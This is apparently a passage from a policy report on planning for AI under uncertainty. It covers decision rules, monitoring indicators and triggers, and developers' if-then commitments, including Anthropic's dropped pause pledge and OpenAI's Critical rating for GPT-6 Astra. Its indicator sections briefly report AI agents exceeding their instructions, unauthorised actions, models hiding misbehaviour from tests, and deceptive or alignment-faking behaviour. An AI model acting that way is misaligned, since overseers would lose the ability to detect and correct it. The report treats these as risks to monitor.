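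Comparing companies that use scenarios with companies that don't would be weak evidence of whether scenarios help, because large, well-run firms can more easily afford a planning team. A convincing test would assign the method at random. A government could give its AI scenarios to half of the teams drafting comparable policies and an ordinary evidence briefing of the same length to the rest. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the scenarios would then judge how well each policy would cope with shocks that neither group had seen. The government could do this in a year or two, but it would measure only the quality of plans on paper. Finding out whether the policies worked better in practice would take until the 2030s. It would also require many teams, because luck affects the result of any single decision.

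## Choosing actions before the questions are settled

Some decisions about AI can't wait until forecasters have a longer track record. Planners who don't know which future is coming can still compare how each action would do in each possible future. Sometimes people with very different forecasts should choose the same action.

### One decision in three futures

Suppose a government must decide in 2028 how far to prepare for AI displacing workers. It could build a complete system of retraining and income support now, wait until displacement appears, or prepare in stages. Preparing in stages means passing the law and running a small scheme now, then expanding it if necessary. AI progress may be slow, medium or fast, roughly as in the three capability trajectories of the Government Office for Science. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds, each the cost of preparing plus the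 harm that remains.

| Action | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Prepare in stages | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Each action is best in one future. To compare them across all three futures, the government can calculate each action's regret, which is the difference between its loss in a future and the lowest possible loss in that future. In the fast future, waiting has a loss of 12 and the lowest possible loss is 4, so waiting has a regret of 8.

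| Action | Regret if slow | Regret if medium | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Prepare in stages | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A government following the statistician Leonard Savage's rule would choose staging, because it has the smallest maximum regret. Under Abraham Wald's older rule, it would choose the action with the smallest worst loss, which is full preparation (4, compared with 6 for staging). A robust action is one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered, so which action qualifies depends on what counts as acceptable. Only staging qualifies if that means a regret of no more than 2, and only full preparation qualifies if it means a loss of no more than 4.

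Neither rule uses probabilities. If the fast future has a probability p and the other two share the rest equally, the expected losses are:

- prepare fully: 3(1 − p) + 4p = 3 + p
- wait: 2(1 − p) + 12p = 2 + 10p
- prepare in stages: 1.5(1 − p) + 6p = 1.5 + 4.5p

Staging always beats waiting under this assumption. It also beats full preparation when p is below about 43%, the point at which 1.5 + 4.5p equals 3 + p. An official who gives the fast future a 5% chance and a colleague who gives it 40% can therefore agree on staging.

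This result depends on giving the three futures equal probability, however. Someone who gives the slow future 85%, the medium one 10% and the fast one 5% should wait, because waiting has an expected loss of 1.0 and staging has one of 1.35.

### What an answer is worth, and when it comes too late

Suppose the fast future has a 20% chance and the others have 40% each. Staging then has the lowest expected loss, 2.4. If the government could learn the true future before choosing, it would wait in the slow future, stage in the medium one and prepare fully in the fast one. Its expected loss would be:

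0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

Knowing the answer for certain would save 0.8 on average, or £800 million. This is the most the government should pay for research for this decision. Real research is never certain, so it would be worth less. Research that raised the estimated chance of the fast future from 20% to 35% would be worth nothing here, because staging would still be the best choice.

Now take the dates from the earlier retraining example. If the government does nothing until an answer arrives in 2031, it can't finish the six-year project before 2037, three years after the fast future would require it. Let L be its loss in the fast future after this delay, and assume that it still has time to respond well in the medium one. Its expected loss is:

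0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × L = 0.8 + 0.2L

If the delay did no harm, L would be 4 and the expected loss would be 1.6, as before. At L = 8, the expected loss is 2.4, the same as staging immediately without an answer. If the delay raises L above 8, the government does worse by waiting for a perfect answer than by acting without one.

The government could also start staging in 2028 and use the answer when it comes. If it learned in 2031 that progress was fast, and so expanded the scheme sooner and cut its loss from 6 to 5, the answer would reduce its loss by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average. That is a quarter of what the same answer would have been worth in 2028.

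### Assumption-based planning

Real planners have to work out which futures matter, what the losses might be and whether a better action exists. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described a method that RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. It starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
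2. Identify those that could fail within the planning period, and how.
3. Choose "signposts", or indicators that an assumption is becoming more or less secure.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption from failing.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

The staged plan assumes the government will notice fast progress early enough to expand the scheme. As a shaping action, the government could persuade AI companies to share their internal data, which might give it earlier warning. As a hedge, it could pass a law allowing emergency payments before the full system is ready.

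Dewar and colleagues also give a test for deciding which actions to take now. An action can wait if a warning will come early enough to carry it out in time, or if it would work quickly even after the assumption has failed. Otherwise, planners should consider acting immediately. For example, if job statistics would give one year's warning and expanding the scheme takes three years, the government can't rely on the statistics. But if it can arrange emergency payments within weeks, it doesn't need to start them until people lose their jobs.

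The Army used the method to plan 25 to 30 years ahead. To stop experts from extending current trends, RAND asked them to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's role. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible, and the planners matched those changes with the assumptions they would break. One assumption was that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. Workshop participants then designed an army for a world in which the United Nations had taken over much of that role.

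Shell hedged while it was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field. It was assuming that gas prices would stay high, but its planners realised that better relations with the Soviet Union could bring cheap Soviet gas into Europe. Shell therefore tried to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. This account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios, so it is not an independent test.

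The method's main weakness is that it protects only against failures that planners think of, and usually considers them one at a time. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, but Dewar and colleagues recommend examining only the ten single failures unless there is a clear reason to consider a combination. There may be such a reason with AI, because if research feedback sped up progress inside a secretive laboratory, the government could lose its warning just when it had less time to respond.

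### Robust decision making

Analysts often try to agree on probabilities first and then look for the best action. RAND researchers led by Robert Lempert developed robust decision making, which starts with possible actions and searches for futures in which they fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The steps are:

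1. Agree on the goals, the possible actions, the uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. Run each action through the model in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Find the conditions that best distinguish the futures where an action fails.
4. Compare what people would gain and lose by choosing one action over another.
5. Design better actions and test them in the same way.

For the invented decision, analysts would replace the three futures with thousands of combinations of AI progress, adoption and construction time. They might find that staging fails mainly when AI improves quickly, firms adopt it within two years and expansion takes more than three years. The government could then look for ways to speed up the expansion without having to agree on how likely that combination is.

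An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They tested the policies in 1,611 futures, all consistent with economic history from 1950 to 2000, although emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The combination did only slightly worse than the tax in those futures and usually did better in the others, which made it the more robust policy.

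*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how seven American states also used the method to plan for water shortages in the Colorado River Basin. Analysts worked out the best set of actions for each of many futures. Actions that appeared in most of these sets became candidates for starting early, and the rest could wait until it was clearer which future was coming.

Testing a plan against many simulated futures gives results that depend on the model used. Running the model thousands of times varies its inputs but cannot add a mechanism that its designers left out. This is a serious problem for AI, because growth models disagree about whether some essential tasks will always need people. If a model assumes they will, even 10,000 runs cannot show how a plan would perform if those tasks stopped needing people. Analysts can reduce the problem by testing each action in rival models, but they then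 have to build and maintain several.

### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues introduced dynamic adaptive policy pathways in 2013. The method plans a sequence of actions and treats each as something that will work only up to a certain point:

1. Set the goals and describe a range of futures.
2. For each action, estimate the conditions under which it would stop meeting the goals.
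3. Estimate when each future would reach those conditions.
4. Map the possible routes from one action to the next, leaving enough time to make each switch.
5. Choose a first action and a preferred route, then monitor conditions and change course when necessary.

Suppose the government's small scheme can support 50,000 displaced workers a year. Displacement passes that number in 2032 in the fast future, in 2037 in the medium one and never in the slow one. If expansion takes three years, the government must decide on it by 2029 in the fast future and by 2034 in the medium one. The map shows that if progress is fast, the first stage would give the government only one year before the next decision.

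Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to water management in the Rhine delta. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans flood protection and freshwater supplies, uses a similar approach and reviews its main decisions every six years. A six-year interval suits dikes and reservoirs because sea levels and average river flows change over decades.

The method's main weakness is that planners have to recognize an approaching limit early enough to switch routes. A time horizon that doubled every four months would double 18 times between reviews held six years apart. AI planners would need to review their routes far more often, and some switches might still take too long. A later government could also refuse to follow the route, even if the indicators clearly supported it.

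### Real options

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price. A real option applies a similar idea to investments such as buildings or public services. The planner identifies a choice worth postponing and compares the cost of keeping it open with the expected benefit. Later, the planner either uses the option or lets it lapse.

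The first stage of the government's scheme is an option to expand. Compared with waiting, staging costs 1 more in the slow future but saves 2 in the medium one and 6 in the fast one. With probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, its net value is:

−0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6

In the 1990s, a health insurer in Chicago built a 33-storey headquarters strong enough to carry 24 more floors and added them about a decade later. If the company hadn't grown, it would have wasted the extra money it spent on the stronger structure.

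The main weakness is that nobody can value such options precisely without good estimates of the probabilities and results. Traders can use market prices to help value an option on shares, but AI displacement has no comparable market. An option can also expire unnoticed. If the government dismissed the staff who understood the scheme, it might still have the legal power to expand the scheme but no practical way to do so.

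### Sorting AI policies by timing

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timetable. Their first group includes government technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, trend monitoring and forums for international coordination, none of which depends on a particular type of AI system. Strict near-term safety requirements, however, make sense only if advanced AI will arrive soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it won't.

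They also match the timing of each kind of policy to the evidence that matters most for it:

| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous capability is demonstrated, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing infrastructure and skills | Continuously | These take years to develop, and stopping and restarting is costly |
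| Employment and welfare | When effects on jobs, wages or productivity appear, using systems built in advance | The effects are measurable, but new systems take years to build |

The approach to employment is close to the staged plan, but Sarma and colleagues recognise that it may fail if AI quickly automates a wide range of office work. Retraining would do little good if there were few comparable jobs. Income support could still help, so the government should probably build it first.

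The case for continuous support of AI research is weaker. Domestic expertise may be useful in every future, but faster development of the most capable systems may not be. If research feedback is strong and alignment proves difficult, subsidising faster development could shorten the time available to make AI safe. Sarma and colleagues write partly with the aim of maintaining American leadership in AI, and someone with different priorities might not call such a subsidy robust.

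### Capability-based planning for AI crises

Governments can also ask what capabilities they would need in a crisis, instead of which crisis is most likely. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for preparing for a wide range of AI crises.

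Their method has three parts. They first choose scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, they aim to cover every combination of three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether anyone intended the outcome. Next, they define each government capability as an action on a target, such as containing AI systems already in use, and rate it in every scenario. The raters ask:

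- whether the capability meets a need in that scenario
- whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation
- whether the response would fail without it
- how effective it would be
- how much harm its side effects would do

Finally, the government chooses a decision rule. One rule counts the scenarios where a capability helps without serious side effects. Another counts only those where it would change the course of the crisis.

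The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. When the researchers counted only decisive effects, institutional mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems in 32%. Coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends them. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking the government's contacts with laboratories, suppliers and allies. Both steps require few resources, so they are reasonable even on such limited evidence.

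The pilot also gives a reason to be careful with staging. All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need advance preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them, with no substitutes. A government that had built half of them might be no better off than one that had built none. In the invented decision, staging cuts the loss from waiting in the fast future from 12 to 6. If a half-built system gave no protection and the loss were 13 instead, staging would be best only when the chance of the fast future was below about 14%.

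The researchers rightly treat their rankings as tentative. The ratings are the team's own judgements, and they give a rough order of priority, but not how much to invest or when. Every scenario in the set is also a crisis, so the method can't show what a government would lose by preparing for a crisis that never happened.

### Does preparing too little cost more than preparing too much?

Many people argue that governments should plan for the early arrival of advanced AI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. The invented losses fit this view, since the largest regret is 8 from waiting and 3 from preparing fully. Sarma and colleagues consider both early and late arrival. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, developers might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulation could be chaotic. If it arrived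 in 2050, an early start would still have produced useful testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring systems.

Opponents reply that money spent on speculative dangers can't help with present ones, and that premature rules can do serious damage:

- Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups.
- Limits on open models could concentrate power in a few laboratories.
- Badly designed restrictions could prevent people from using AI for defence.
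- Researchers may abandon useful projects, and nobody can count discoveries that were never made.

These losses are spread across many people and appear slowly, so officials may give them less weight than a visible disaster that the public would blame on them. Opponents add that the argument for precaution has no natural limit, because even a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any expense.

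If premature rules added 3 to the loss from full preparation in the slow and medium futures, staging would remain the best choice until the chance of the fast future reached about 69%, instead of 43%. If a half-built system gave no protection, the threshold would be 14%. The government therefore needs to examine the losses as carefully as the probabilities. Two officials who agree that the fast future has a 30% chance could still choose differently if one worries about premature rules and the other about half-built systems.

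The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap, useful in many futures and easy to reverse. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should assume the earlier plausible dates for dangerous capabilities, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building testing facilities too soon. This is a good reason to build the facilities, but it doesn't by itself justify restricting what developers may release. A restriction that expired unless the legislature renewed it would be easier to correct than a permanent one, but companies would still have to pay to comply while it was in force.

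The two teams also disagree about how well preparations for one future work in another. Sarma and colleagues think planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones, while Mengesha and colleagues argue that capabilities designed for one scenario rarely generalise well. Both can be right about different preparations. For example, a team that can test many kinds of AI model is likely to be useful in more futures than a detailed response plan for one kind of attack.

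### How an extreme scenario can decide the result

One objection to robust planning is that it gives too much weight to whichever extreme scenario the planners happened to include. Suppose someone adds an explosive future to the invented decision, with losses of 10 for full preparation, 25 for staging and 40 for waiting. Staging's largest regret rises from 2 to 15, while full preparation's stays at 3. Under the regret rule, the planners would now choose full preparation, although they have learned nothing new about AI.

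Expected loss gives a different answer if the explosive future is unlikely. If it has a probability q and the other three keep their 40:40:20 proportions, staging and full preparation are equally good when:

2.4(1 − q) + 25q = 3.2(1 − q) + 10q, so q ≈ 5%

Below 5%, staging still has the lower expected loss. The regret rule selects full preparation even if the chance is one in a million.

Adding an extreme future in the opposite direction can change the result again. Suppose that in a fifth future, early rules allow a few companies to dominate the economy for decades. Waiting is the best action there, and full preparation does 15 worse. The largest regret from full preparation is then also 15, so it ties with staging as long as staging's regret in the new future is no more than 15.

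A set of scenarios can be biased even if it assigns no probabilities. The US government's National Planning Scenarios, which it used to list the capabilities it needed, were skewed towards terrorism, the subject of 12 of the 15. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their own choice of scenarios also implicitly gives some possibilities more weight than others, and that their set fits the UK's Take-Off scenario better than Slow Burn. They choose scenarios by stated distinctions so that critics can see the bias. Explicit weights would require the predictions that the method is meant to avoid.

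Planners can avoid choosing exact weights by reporting the probability at which the preferred action changes, which is about 5% in the example with four futures. As with the precaution against Take-Off, officials then need to resolve their disagreement only if some of their estimates are above that figure and others are below it.

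## Monitoring indicators and setting triggers

A staged plan works only if planners notice in time that the next stage is due. An indicator is something observable that shows which answer to an open question is becoming more likely. A trigger is a stated level of an indicator at which planners review the plan or begin an agreed action.

### From a question to an indicator

"Will AI spread quickly through the economy?" is too vague to monitor. A planner can turn it into an indicator in four steps:

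1. **State what each answer predicts.** In August 2026, 22% of US businesses used AI, and the share was rising by about six percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 28% in August 2027. A planner who expects fast diffusion might predict at least twice the pace, or 34% or more.
2. **Choose a measure on which the predictions differ.** The share of businesses using AI passes this test. National productivity fails it for now, because a J-curve and a lasting disappointment look the same in the early years.
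3. **Fix the source and the frequency.** Here the source is the US Census Bureau's question about AI in any business function, and the planner reads it every August. A planner with a trigger at 15% and no fixed wording would have reacted to the Bureau's change of question in November 2025.
4. **Say in advance which reading would change the plan.** This planner chooses 32%.

Bayes' rule shows how far the reading should move the planner's belief. Suppose the planner gives fast diffusion a 30% chance and would expand a retraining scheme if that chance passed 50%. The planner also thinks that a reading of 32% or more has a 70% chance if diffusion is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. After such a reading, the chance of fast diffusion is:

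(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 67%

After a lower reading, it is:

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 13%

The planner would therefore expand the scheme in the first case and hold it steady in the second. The probabilities are invented, but writing them down beforehand makes it harder for someone who expected fast diffusion to claim, after a reading of 29%, that the figure was never going to be higher.

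The same arithmetic helps reject weak indicators before anyone pays to collect them. To raise the probability of fast diffusion from 30% to 50%, the planner needs a reading at least 2.3 times as likely under fast diffusion as under slow. The adoption reading is 4.7 times as likely. If a rise in national productivity had a 25% chance under fast diffusion and a 20% chance under slow, seeing it would raise the planner's probability only to 35%, which would not change the plan.

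Frequent readings add less information than their number suggests. High readings in three consecutive surveys, in July, August and September, mostly repeat the same information, so they put the chance of fast diffusion much closer to 67% than to 98%. The planner would get 98% by wrongly treating the three readings as independent evidence.

### Indicators for the five questions

Sarma and colleagues offer a starting list of five kinds of indicator. Two concern capability: scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation, and whether performance keeps improving as training runs get more expensive. The share of AI research that AI systems carry out relates to takeoff. Productivity effects and the depth of adoption relate to diffusion, and tests of skills such as hacking relate to national security. The list has no separate entry for alignment or access.

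The table also has a column for current status, which quickly became obsolete, so every reading in such a table needs a date. In early 2026 the team described frontier models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier.

The RAND team separately rates the robustness of signals as high for trends in computing power and investment, medium for the continuation of scaling laws, and low for forecasts of specific dates or economic effects. These ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, so a robust signal may still predict poorly. For example, sceptics and optimists both expect AI companies to spend heavily next year, so heavy spending will not change either side's mind.

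The table below covers the five open questions that divide the forecasts, with two indicators for each.

| Question | Indicator | Who publishes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% and 80% time horizons | METR | Mostly software tasks; imprecise for the strongest models; depends on how METR counts cheating |
| Capability | Scores on new tests of unfamiliar problems | ARC Prize Foundation | Developers can train for the format; the software around a model can add many points |
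| Diffusion | Share of firms using AI in any business function | US Census Bureau | Counts light and heavy users alike |
| Diffusion | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, from ADP payrolls | Remote work, education and interest rates may explain part of a fall |
| Research feedback | Share of research tasks that AI leads or completes without help | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies grade themselves; the share can rise without faster research |
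| Research feedback | Yearly gain in the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | More chips or staff can also raise it |
| Alignment | Share of test runs in which agents exceed their instructions | UK AI Security Institute and METR | Models may recognise tests; the figure mixes skill with willingness |
| Alignment | Unauthorised actions outside tests | Developers and the organisations affected | Nobody publishes the number of uneventful runs; a closer search finds more cases |
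| Access | Months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one | Planners must work it out, for example from Artificial Analysis scores | Developers may tune open models to the benchmarks |
| Access | Who may use the strongest models in full | OpenAI, Google and other developers | Announced terms may not match actual access |

Changes in most of these indicators are obviously good or bad, but changes in the alignment indicators are ambiguous. A sudden fall in misbehaviour during tests could mean that developers have fixed the problem or that models have learned to hide it. A planner should therefore set one trigger that prompts restrictions after a sharp rise in misbehaviour and another that prompts a deeper examination of the model after an unexplained fall.

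The pairs are also more informative when read together. If Anthropic reported that AI led 60% of its research while Epoch AI's index kept rising at 14 points a year, the most likely explanation would be that automation was replacing human work without speeding it up. If both rose sharply, the evidence for strong research feedback would be much better.

### The lead-time problem

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare a response, which must be ready by the time AI systems can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person 160 hours (about a month of full-time work). The warning must then come at least 12 months before AI systems reach that level. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar milestone, autonomous software projects lasting several weeks, as a reason to revise any plan that assumes longer timelines.

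If the response takes L months and the time horizon doubles every D months, the trigger belongs at:

160 × 2^(−L/D) hours

A new model's horizon also takes time to become public. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and METR presented its update about two and a half months later, on 20 November. The last column adds that delay to the 12 months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Trigger | Trigger with the delay |
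|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 49 hours | 38 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 20 hours | 13 hours |
| 3 months | 4 | 10 hours | 6 hours |

With the tasks it had in May 2026, METR could reliably measure time horizons only up to 16 hours, so triggers at 20 and 49 hours were too high to check reliably. METR could have checked a trigger at 10 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

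Even that reading would not have settled whether to act, because its confidence interval, 5 to 66 hours, contained all three triggers. Whatever a government believed about the doubling time, it would have started its response if it acted on the upper limit, but not if it waited for the lower limit to reach its trigger. The interval spans 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is 15 months of progress, which is longer than the whole time needed to prepare.

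On METR's newer suite, which has longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon needs only two more doublings to reach 160 hours, which would take 14, 8 or 6 months at the three rates. A response that began on the day of Astra's release would be ready two months early at the slowest rate, but four or six months late at the others. A government that waited for METR's November figure before starting would be slightly late even at the slowest rate.

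Planners could ease the problem in two ways. They could shorten the response by doing the slow parts in advance, such as passing laws and agreeing contracts. If the remaining work took four months instead of 12, and the horizon doubled every four months, the trigger would rise from 20 hours to 80. They could also use the 80% horizon, which is much shorter and so falls where METR has more tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 9% of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a trigger of 20 hours at 50% success corresponds to just under two hours at 80%. The ratio may differ for later models, so planners would have to check it with each release.

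If neither is enough, the government has to start responding based on a forecast. It should then judge the cost of the response as a hedge that may prove unnecessary.

### False alarms

Early triggers produce more false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that a dangerous capability is less than 12 months away. An indicator raises the alarm in 90% of such years, but also in 20% of the others. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

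(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 33%

An indicator that misses only 10% of real cases can still produce two false alarms for every real one. If the government also required an alarm from a second, independent indicator with the same error rates, 69% of the joint alarms would be real, but it would miss 19% of real cases. The gain would be smaller in practice because AI indicators are seldom independent. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index, for example, both rely heavily on software tasks.

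A government can scale its response to the strength of the warning. One indicator reaching its trigger might be enough to order a new evaluation or put staff on notice, while spending large sums or restricting a product might require two. This limits the expense and disruption of false alarms, and makes officials more likely to keep paying attention to later warnings.

### Measures that people have reasons to distort

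Sarma and colleagues blame much of the weakness of AI benchmarks on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. Meta entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the version it released. OpenAI paid to develop the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced a new model's results.

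A developer gains from a high score in mathematics but may lose from a high score on a test of dangerous abilities, if that score triggers expensive obligations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes this problem in Anthropic's earlier safety policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A planner should therefore suspect that results are inflated on tests used to market a model and deflated on tests that could lead to restrictions.

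Evaluators outside the laboratories can reduce both distortions by using secret test questions and replacing them often. They can do little about data that only the laboratories hold, such as how far AI has automated in-house research. No laboratory wants to be the first to publish such figures, since they could help rivals and attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the laboratories agree on a standard format now, so that they can share the data quickly if coordination becomes necessary.

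Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes some of this information in a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold between reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such risks. This shortens the delay, but the 30 days don't include the time Anthropic takes to decide.

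### Binding commitments or structured review

A trigger can start either a fixed response or a discussion. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of fixed responses for AI, describes them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not.

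In the paper's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could deploy a model with this capability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve advance commitments.

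Such a rule is attractive mainly because people can agree on it without agreeing on dates. A person who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards soon, while one who expects it in 2060 agrees to little more than paying for regular testing.

Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold is harder. The ideal experiment would give the model to some novices and not to others, then see who managed to build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers could use harmless substitutes in a laboratory, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most evaluations instead ask questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show that a model is close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards becoming compulsory when tests show the capability is near. The buffer serves the same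 purpose as an early trigger in the lead-time calculation and produces false alarms for the same reason.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of tripwires that automatically set off a fixed response, and recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan instead. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single one of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy.

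*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule from 2020 that would have halted development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. The post argues that models have since shown all or nearly all of the behaviors it lists, so companies should pause now. On this view, the old thresholds were sound and people got used to crossing them. But one deceptive answer in a test could have set off such a rule, halting development over a very minor case, which supports RAND's point about specifying thresholds early. Still, if a rule is written down, people who no longer want to follow it have to explain why.

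Mengesha and colleagues say that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. They add that AI developers set different thresholds, which outsiders can't reliably check. They still think if-then commitments are useful, because people can agree on who will do what without having to predict when it will be needed. They want governments to verify and enforce these commitments, and to decide well in advance who would act and with what powers.

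### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy linked levels of capability to required safeguards, and the company pledged to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the pause pledge. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

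In the policy, Anthropic justifies the change with a collective-action argument. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause.

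The pledge was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the earlier policy that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should absolutely hold the company to the policy. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any lab worthless.

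Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that commitments can push a company to prepare even if they aren't ironclad, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. Some evidence supports this. Under the old policy, Anthropic said its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next standard, and it has kept the safeguards those teams built. But embarrassment is a weak constraint if a company can rewrite the standard before it falls short.

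The new policy is closer to structured review. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the explanation depends heavily on what competitors are doing, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay only when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the oversight trust asks for a review, which may stay private. Williams and Freund became more positive about the change as they studied it, but they say Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework".

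One of the remaining thresholds shows that a precise rule can be hard to apply. Anthropic's July version treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one, so if software and computing power together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

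METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times extends well to either side. METR also uses a different baseline from Anthropic, which compares against the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. In February, Anthropic was instead using progress from 2018 to 2024. An automatic response would have depended on whether the threshold had been crossed, which the data cannot settle, but a reviewer could act on the fact that it is close. Anyone who uses a developer's threshold as a trigger should record which version they are using.

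### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and the highest is Critical. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the 2024 version of OpenAI's rules barred the company from continuing to develop a model that still rated Critical after safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI began releasing it two days later but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

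The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, as a buffer should, and to restrict the most dangerous functions. But the Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. This does not prove that OpenAI broke a promise, because it has revised its rules since 2024 and the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Still, a government that had relied on the 2024 rules to keep a Critical-rated model off the market would have planned badly.

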